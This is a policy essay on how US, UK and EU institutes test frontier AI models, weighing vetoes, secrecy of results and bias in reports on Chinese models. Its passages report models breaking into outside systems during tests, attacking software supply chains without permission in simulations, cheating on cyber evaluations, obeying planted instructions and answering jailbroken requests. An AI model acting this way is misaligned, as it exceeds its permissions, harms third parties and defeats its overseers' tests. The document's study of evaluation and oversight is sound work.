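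CAISI did not make the decision in either case. It tested GPT-5.6, and politicians and their advisers decided what to ask for. But CAISI was part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic. An engineer explaining a model's weaknesses to CAISI in June could reasonably have assumed that this might reach Lutnick, who could take the model off the market. Formally separating the tester from the decision-maker does little to encourage candour when both report to the same person.

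### Who checks the threshold?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection to the order, which is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the director sets the threshold badly or misreads a result, no outside expert is in a position to notice. Ropes & Gray point out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether their models will qualify. A gatekeeper's rule is supposed to let developers plan, but companies that haven't seen this one can't plan around it.

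The federation proposes placing outside assessors between the developers and the agencies. It suggests using federally funded research and development centres, laboratories that work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies authorise cloud services after independent security assessments.

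The federation concedes that this "adds required time and resources", but considers the burden manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That addresses the expense better than the delay. An assessor that needed ten days to repeat the most important tests and write up its view would use a third of the longest window the order allows. The government would then have to test less, start the assessor before its own tests had finished, or ask developers to wait longer, and developers had already objected to 90 days.

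These assessors would also have limited independence. Under the proposal the Defense Department would designate them, and the NSA is part of that department. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies in their favour, which is fair if the danger is technical error. But a centre that depends on defence contracts could tell the NSA that its benchmark has a bug much more easily than it could say that the director had designated a model for political reasons.

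The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. This part would take much less time, because NIST could write the criteria once and apply them to every model. It would also give NIST, a civilian agency, a substantive task in a process where it is otherwise only consulted.

### The European AI Office

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in combining the roles of testing models and deciding on their release. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though a particular launch may still be worth more to a company than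 the fine would cost it.

The Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Commission's power resembles a recall more than a licence. It is similar to the American controls on Fable 5, except that it is backed by a statute. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so European law already allows something close to the federation's outside assessors. It can also fine a developer for refusing access, which neither the British nor the American institute can do.

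The first serious use of these powers may come soon. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), the Commission judged the documents the companies had volunteered inadequate and sent each company two formal requests for information. In the second round, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had answered everything by 24 November.

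On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could decide in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officially the Commission is still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach or fined anyone.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act under the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says it clearly does not apply to them. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act inside a test, but could act once a model had escaped and affected the European market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment,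 in which case the exemption might not help the companies much.

If Scannell is right, the office with the strongest formal powers could restrict a model that customers are using but could do nothing about a more capable one that the company is still testing. Some of the most worrying behaviour has occurred in models at that stage, and a licence to release would not cover them either.

### Candour and the power to say no

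The European inquiries also test how enforcement affects companies' candour. Much of what the Commission knows about the incidents began with the companies' own announcements, and ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), a Cypriot agency report, links the expected proceedings to those disclosures. A company that finds a similar incident next year will remember this. But silence is also risky, because the victims of a break-in may notice it themselves and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The incentive to keep quiet is probably strongest for things that only the developer could know.

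A tester without a veto, by contrast, may be told everything and still have no influence. Huawei's centre in Banbury could only issue warnings, and the government didn't ban new Huawei 5G equipment until two years after the first damaging report. AI developers release new models far more often than telephone networks replace their equipment, so a warning that takes a year to have an effect will usually be too late.

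An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems trade off. Suppose 20 new models are dangerous. A tester that can only advise has the developers' full cooperation and finds 18 of them. Developers hold back 12 of those and release the other six. If the tester has a veto, developers volunteer less, so it finds only 14, but it blocks all of them.

| Of 20 dangerous models | Tester can only advise | Tester has a veto |
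|---|---|---|
| Kept off the market | 12 | 14 |
| Released after a warning to officials | 6 | 0 |
| Released without anyone in government knowing | 2 | 6 |

The veto keeps two more dangerous models off the market than advice does, but leaves officials unaware of four more. Which is better depends on how much harm a warning prevents. If every dangerous model would do one unit of harm, and a warning prevents a share w of it, the harm is 6(1 − w) + 2 under advice and 6 under a veto. Advice is therefore better when w is more than a third. If developers heeded only half of the warnings, nine models would be released after a warning, and advice would be better only if w exceeded five ninths, or about 56%.

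For hacking, w could be fairly high, because defenders who know what a model can do can repair the software it would attack. For biological weapons it is probably much lower, because nobody can protect a whole population in a month. The argument for a veto is therefore stronger for biological weapons, but Executive Order 14409 deals only with hacking. The example leaves out safe models that a veto would wrongly block, which would count against the veto in both fields.

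The case for a veto also assumes that officials would use it only against dangerous models. The James Madison Institute doubts this. It argues that if developers need the government's approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, which may start with safety but extend to what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, shares this worry and adds that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. If developers fear this, they have a reason to hide things from a gatekeeper even when their models are safe.

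In its statement protesting against the loss of Fable 5, Anthropic nevertheless said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress allow the executive to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. A time limit would reduce what a developer stands to lose by being candid, but even a few weeks' delay can matter a great deal when a competitor is about to launch.

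The power to decide on release could belong to officials outside the testing institute, who would act on its results. The testers would not have to announce the decision, but developers would still know where the evidence came from. A court reviewing the decision would want to see that evidence, which might include things an engineer had told the testers in confidence.

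## Secret results and public reports

An institute that leaves release decisions to others still has to decide what to publish about each model it tests. Its threat assessment work gives it reason to publish almost nothing, but to reassure the public it must publish every serious finding. It often has room to compromise, because a test produces several kinds of information and the good reasons for secrecy rarely apply to all of them.

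### What an institute can keep secret

In the hospital example, the institute could conceal the test questions (the copied network and the password the model starts with), the methods (the testers' tools and prompts, and the route the model took), the threshold (the score at which officials would act), the result (seven successes in twenty attempts), or the fact that it tested the model at all.

A full record of how the model got from the receptionist's password to the drug pumps would show others how to carry out the attack. That is a good reason to withhold the method and most details of the task, but a weaker reason to withhold the score, because a score of seven doesn't show anyone how to break into a hospital. Criminals may learn from the score which model to try, but this helps them only if they can get hold of the model.

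Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, which is why Scale keeps the DualChem questions private. The same reason partly justifies keeping thresholds secret. A developer that knows officials will act at five successes in twenty could adjust its model until it scores four, without making it much safer. This reason does not apply to publishing a score after the test.

The need to protect intelligence sources can justify keeping almost anything about a test secret. If testers built a task from what spies had learned about one hacking group, publishing the task could show that group what the government knows. But this reason applies to fewer tests than the phrase "national security" suggests. CAISSI, for example, leads only unclassified tests.

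Developers also have secrets, such as how a safeguard works or that a new model exists. The model's existence usually becomes public when it launches.

| | Attack recipes | Spoiled tests | Intelligence sources | Developers' secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Methods | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Where they reveal how safeguards work |
| Threshold | No | Partly | Sometimes | No |
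| Result | Only the details | No | Rarely | Until launch |
| Fact of the test | No | No | Only if spies obtained the model | Until launch |

The institute would find it hard to justify hiding a plain score for a model already on sale, or the fact that it tested the model. Officials could reply that a series of individually harmless chemistry scores might together show a weapon-maker which step the government considers hardest. This worry seems reasonable for chemistry and biology, but it is less convincing for hacking, where the people who need to repair their systems also learn from the results.

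### The American publication halt

The US centre was still publishing results on 1 May 2026, when it released its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but there were already signs of a more secretive approach. That month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

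On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its AI model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

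Concern was reportedly growing that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding methods, but it doesn't obviously justify stopping whole reports. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

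Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Under that arrangement, a company might not learn how its own model performed.

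The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made the letter public four days later. CAISI has continued to publish some research, although the title suggests a complete stop and ABC News reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists three model assessments published since the reported instruction, covering GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with UK AISI. The centre has also published guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and its draft guide to measuring uplift.

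Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so all three assessments concern Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the Journal's report, so CAISI assessed a new model and published the results while the pause was supposedly in force. The instruction may always have exempted foreign models, or officials may have relaxed it, but nobody has published its text.

The June instruction also did not end a regular series of reports on American models. The last assessment of an American model on NIST's list appears to be the joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The centre announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it was counting tests, and it has published only a handful of assessments.

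CAISI's silence mattered in June, when the government's export controls took Anthropic's model offline. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier. A short public account of CAISI's findings might have shown whether the company or the officials gave the better explanation for the controls.

The pause was meant to last while officials implemented the order. They finished its main framework in August, but three months later there was still no sign that reports on American models would resume. By then staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An instruction not to publish could therefore reach them without going through NIST, and it might leave little written record.

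### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 was finished, but would not describe its contents. The official said that even if things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

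The three leading developers had already seen how the framework would work, though smaller developers, customers and most members of Congress had not. This considerably weakens the case for secrecy, because developers are the people most able to spoil a test.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part, how officials chose the "trusted partners" who get early access, and what law authorised the scheme. It sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

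The complaint objects to the secrecy on safety grounds as well as open-government grounds. Within about six weeks of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Companies and evaluators then began work on preventing a repeat, but they could not find out whether the government's own reviews tested for this kind of failure, so they might be duplicating its work or leaving the same gap.

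*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter from more than two dozen other organisations with very different politics, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They also called for the framework's release, warning of a loss of public trust and arguing that secrecy could entrench the largest companies. The next day, 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework.

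The lawsuit quickly produced documents. By 15 September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter withholding 30 records, totalling 60 pages, on behalf of the four agencies. The records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy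 in September.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may always have been classified. Exemption 5 could also be hard to defend in court if companies have seen the text.

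Some of the seven pages may deserve protection. They might, for example, describe where the government stores unreleased models, which could help a thief. But the agencies claimed that they could not reasonably separate out anything fit for release. The list of withheld records does give the document's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

### What the public can learn from silence

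Withholding results affects how much people can learn from the published ones. To compare publication policies using invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that the institute's tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The institute would then have 240 adverse results, 160 of them about dangerous models, and 760 clean results, 40 of them about dangerous models it missed.

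| What the institute does | What the public sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes every result | A clean report | 40 / 760 = 5.3% |
| Presents half of the adverse results as clean | A clean report | 120 / 880 = 13.6% |
| Withholds only the adverse results | Silence | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| Withholds the adverse results and a random half of the rest | Silence | 180 / 620 = 29% |
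| Publishes nothing | Silence | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

If the institute publishes all its results honestly, a clean report lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 5.3%. If it presents half of its adverse results as clean, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 13.6%, even though the testing is just as good.

Withholding only adverse results does little to hide them. If people know that the institute tests every model and publishes every clean result, they can infer from its silence about a model that the result was adverse. They would arrive at the same 67% as they would from a published warning. To keep an adverse result secret, the institute therefore has to withhold clean results too.

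If the institute also withholds a random half of the clean results, a model with no public report has only a 29% chance of being dangerous. This protects the developer and the analysts much better. But 380 models with clean results then get no public report, even though 360 of them are safe, and their developers have reason to complain.

Hiding which models were tested has much the same effect. If the institute tests a random half of the 1,000 models without disclosing which ones, and publishes only the clean results, a model with no published result again has a 29% chance of being dangerous, because most such models were never tested. This explains why an analyst might want to conceal the list of tested models even though it contains no instructions for an attack.

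The US centre tells the public nothing about most American models (the last row of the table), so its silence about any one model is neither reassuring nor alarming. Developers can change this by announcing clean results, which they have every reason to do. Once several have done so, people will wonder about those that haven't. Anthropic described the government's tests of Fable 5 in its protest at losing the model. The public therefore heard about a government test from the company with the most to gain, though its account may well be accurate.

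The government could forbid such announcements. It could also publish its own version, which would serve the public much better.

### A random number standard with a possible back door

NIST has already damaged its reputation by relying on a secretive partner, the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. The generator multiplies each point by a secret number r. It takes its output from rQ and its next secret number from rP.

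An outsider who sees the output should not be able to work out the next secret number. But whoever chose the points might know a number d for which P = dQ. In that case

d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP.

That person could take a block of output, recover rQ, multiply it by d and predict everything the generator would produce next. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each block, so recovering rQ would mean trying up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

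Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had taken control of writing this one. Their reports drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014, although nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows d.

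The suspicion still forced NIST to reopen its random number standards to public comment and ask outside experts to review its procedures. The experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point Q, apparently to gain the access that people suspected the NSA of having. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, after experts from several countries, including American allies, said they did not trust the agency.

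NIST's staff may have acted in good faith, but users could not tell because they did not know how the NSA had chosen the points. Under Executive Order 14409, NIST is again the junior partner in work that the NSA leads and outsiders cannot inspect. If the secret benchmark later turned out to favour one company or serve an intelligence purpose, people would have reason to doubt CAISSI's public guidance too, including the parts the NSA had no role in.

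Unlike the random number generator, which companies built into their products, a benchmark isn't installed on anyone's computer, so a bad one can't give spies access. But the present case is worse in that a researcher who suspects a flaw in the classified benchmark has nothing to examine. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem in the generator because NIST had published the method.

### What UK AISI publishes

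Britain's institute publishes far more about named American models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, but UK AISI published a report on its cyber abilities that month. AISI found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

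The report disclosed that a test had taken place, what kind of tasks it used and broadly how the model did. It left the public to judge how worried to be. The institute had no threshold to hide because there was no pass mark. Restricted access probably also made publication safer, since criminals could not simply sign up for the model. Network defenders still learned from the report what they would soon have to face.

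UK AISI also publishes unwelcome findings about models already on sale. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than the company's earlier models had. (Such an attack hides harmful code in software that other people rely on.) In July it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, which reflects badly on its own tests as well as on the models. It sometimes publishes methods too. In a February post, it introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

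Test findings can also become public through developers' documents. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, its findings may have stayed confidential, or it may have had fewer people looking. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan.

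UK AISI still publishes selectively. By the end of 2025 it had published separate reports on only a few of the models it had tested. Its trends report pools two years of evaluations, so it shows how models in general are improving but not necessarily how a particular one did. Its 2026 posts that name a general-purpose model in the title or summary concern hacking or the model's conduct, and none of them gives a named model's results in chemistry or biology. This may be sensible, since the public could do little with such results, but it means readers can't infer anything about a particular model from the absence of published findings on biological weapons.

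The posts name models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies, but no title or summary names one from London-based Google DeepMind. Google's models may have been less notable for hacking, or UK AISI may have agreed different terms with the company. Readers also can't rule out that the institute is gentler with a company Britain regards as partly its own.

All of this depends on the goodwill of the people in charge, because Parliament has not given UK AISI a duty to publish, and ministers could impose a pause like the American one without passing a law.

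### Publishing more without giving away secrets

A short public summary of every test would meet most objections about revealing attack recipes. For the hospital model, it could give the version tested, whether the safeguards were on, the kind of task and the success rate, but omit the attack method. However, whoever writes the summary can make a bad result look good by choosing what to mention. For example, "The model did not complete every simulated attack" would be accurate for a model that succeeded in seven of twenty attempts. A standard form with the same fields for every model would make this harder.

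Published criteria would help developers as well as the public. An institute can describe which abilities concern it and what happens after an adverse result, while keeping the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold secret. It should announce beforehand which results it will publish. Otherwise officials will decide case by case, and they will be most tempted to withhold a report when it embarrasses someone they know. The American framework would be a good one to publish first, because the companies it governs have already seen it.

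Delaying publication works well for results about hacking. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and an institute could do the same for hospitals. But it would have to delay every report by 90 days, including clean ones, so that silence during that time reveals nothing about the result. If it published clean reports at once and delayed only adverse ones, readers could infer the 67% chance of danger in the table from silence in the first week.

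Protect Democracy points out that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so if every report is delayed by 90 days, some may describe models that customers have already replaced. Readers can still use such a report to judge whether officials acted sensibly, but it comes too late for someone deciding which model to use. Delay is less useful for findings about biological weapons, because a recipe may be just as dangerous after three months.

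The government can let reviewers with security clearance read the full records of results that must stay secret. Suppose an institute presents half of its adverse results as clean, as in the second row of the table. Of its 880 clean reports, 120 (13.6%) would conceal adverse results. A reviewer who compared ten of the 880, chosen at random, with the original results would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one such report, because 1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.77. With twenty reports, the chance rises to about 95%. At the scale of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations, a small team could read them all.

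The reviewers would need a complete list of tests, or the institute could leave out the awkward ones. They would also need the right to tell the public that a report was misleading, even when they could not explain why. Huawei's centre in Banbury had a similar arrangement, in which its engineers worked in secret but its oversight board published its conclusions. In the United States, a congressional committee could act as the reviewer, and it could start by asking to see the seven-page framework.

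## Assessing foreign models while promoting the home industry

The US centre, CAISI, appears to have published no assessment of an American model since December 2024, but it has published six of Chinese models. It also has a duty to American industry. The first of the six, from September 2025, describes CAISI as part of NIST's effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That duty gives it a reason to find American models ahead. It also has a reason not to flatter them, because officials who underestimate a rival will prepare for the wrong threats.

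### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

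The gap was wider in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than American ones to obey hostile instructions planted in material they were handling. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

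Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the claim of American dominance over DeepSeek, but they can't support a warning about foreign AI in general, which includes French and Korean models, because CAISI tested only one company's models. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2, but this is a weaker complaint, since any report will miss a model released as testing ends.

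CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. The comparison is useful to buyers, but evidence from one model doesn't fully support a conclusion about comparable U.S. models in general.

### Three more Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. CAISI tested the model on eight benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. Kimi scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark and 40.0% on the other, while GPT-5 scored 65.6% and 73.5%. On one set of mathematics problems Kimi scored 93.1%, the highest of the seven models in CAISI's table.

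Kimi did, however, beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks. CAISI published these scores and wrote that Kimi had improved on the previous open-weight frontier, but did not mention in its summary that the model Kimi had overtaken was American.

CAISI (2026) next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. It compared the model mainly with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, on nine benchmarks in five fields, and concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

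To get a lag from nine sets of scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 came out at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The lag is the time since American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

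CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. The model's overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities matched those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On PortBench, a private programming test, it scored 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it was about level with both in mathematics. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that required it to build an attack.

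### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model that covered only hacking.

Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts milestones from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws,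 and Kimi K3 on none.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the model explores the network, breaks in through a website, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, tampers with the company's software supply chain and finally takes the data.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
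|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best American models completed it six and seven times out of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack but gives little indication of how often. Reaching step 17 is also less than half the work, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge.

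UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and said that Kimi K3's hosting had restricted them to a few tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. They also acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had built in. They judged that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack.

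Lutnick posted that the report "shows that Kimi K3 remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". This was accurate about hacking, but he left out that the tests were preliminary, that Kimi K3 had completed a whole attack, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

Other people in Washington could use the opposite result. Six days before the joint report, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called Kimi K3's top place in a coding ranking "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he was arguing for a hands-off approach so that America could keep its lead. Lobbyists were urging the government to treat Chinese open models as a security threat, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Promoting American industry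 could therefore push CAISI to either understate or exaggerate a Chinese model's abilities.

### How a true report can tilt

A report can mislead even when all its numbers are correct, perhaps most through its choice of comparison model. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the American models in the joint test were unnamed. CAISI had named the American models it used in its GLM-5.2 report earlier that month, and comparing Kimi K3 with their ExploitBench scores gives a different impression of its ability.

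| Model | ExploitBench score | Report |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Joint report |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Joint report |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | Joint report |

Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed leaders but only about 6 behind Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The two reports are not perfectly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the second. Kimi K3 can still fairly be described as either far behind the best models or close to last spring's flagship.

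The table also leaves out the effect of safeguards, because the testers had switched off the filters around the American models. Criminals can't easily get an American model without its filters, but they can download Kimi K3. The gap in what criminals can use is therefore smaller than the gap in the table, and Kimi K3 may even be more useful to them than the American models.

The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 assessment, DeepSeek averaged about 91% and Opus 4.6 about 89%. On the other four, which cover hacking, programming and abstract puzzles, DeepSeek averaged 49% and Opus 62%. The science and mathematics scores do little to separate the models, because every model scored at least 87% on four of those five tests and had little room to pull ahead. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results and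 published all nine, so nobody can fairly accuse it of picking the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But an institute that commits to its tests in advance can still choose fields in which it expects its own country's models to win.

The joint report on Kimi K3 covered only hacking, probably one of the model's weakest fields. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and that it ranked above Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this unevenness. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 very little about hacking. If this explanation is right, readers who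 judged Kimi K3 by the report would have underestimated it at most other work.

Price comparisons involve just as much discretion. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared costs on the tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This method suits a buyer looking for the cheapest model of a given quality. But it leaves out the comparison with GPT-5.5, whose current customers would find DeepSeek much cheaper and much weaker. It also ignores the cost of failed attempts, because it counts only solved tasks.

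Even at list prices, which model is cheaper depends on the task. China's DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and $3.48 for output, while the American GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, DeepSeek would be cheaper only when the output was about as long as the input or longer. It would therefore cost less for tasks that need long chains of reasoning, but more for summarising long contracts.

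CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The score rose from 36.7% to 50.5% on one of the two hacking benchmarks and from 86.2% to 93.1% on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. The phrase is defensible because the score on the other hacking benchmark did not change, but an evaluator with no stake in promoting American models might have left out "only".

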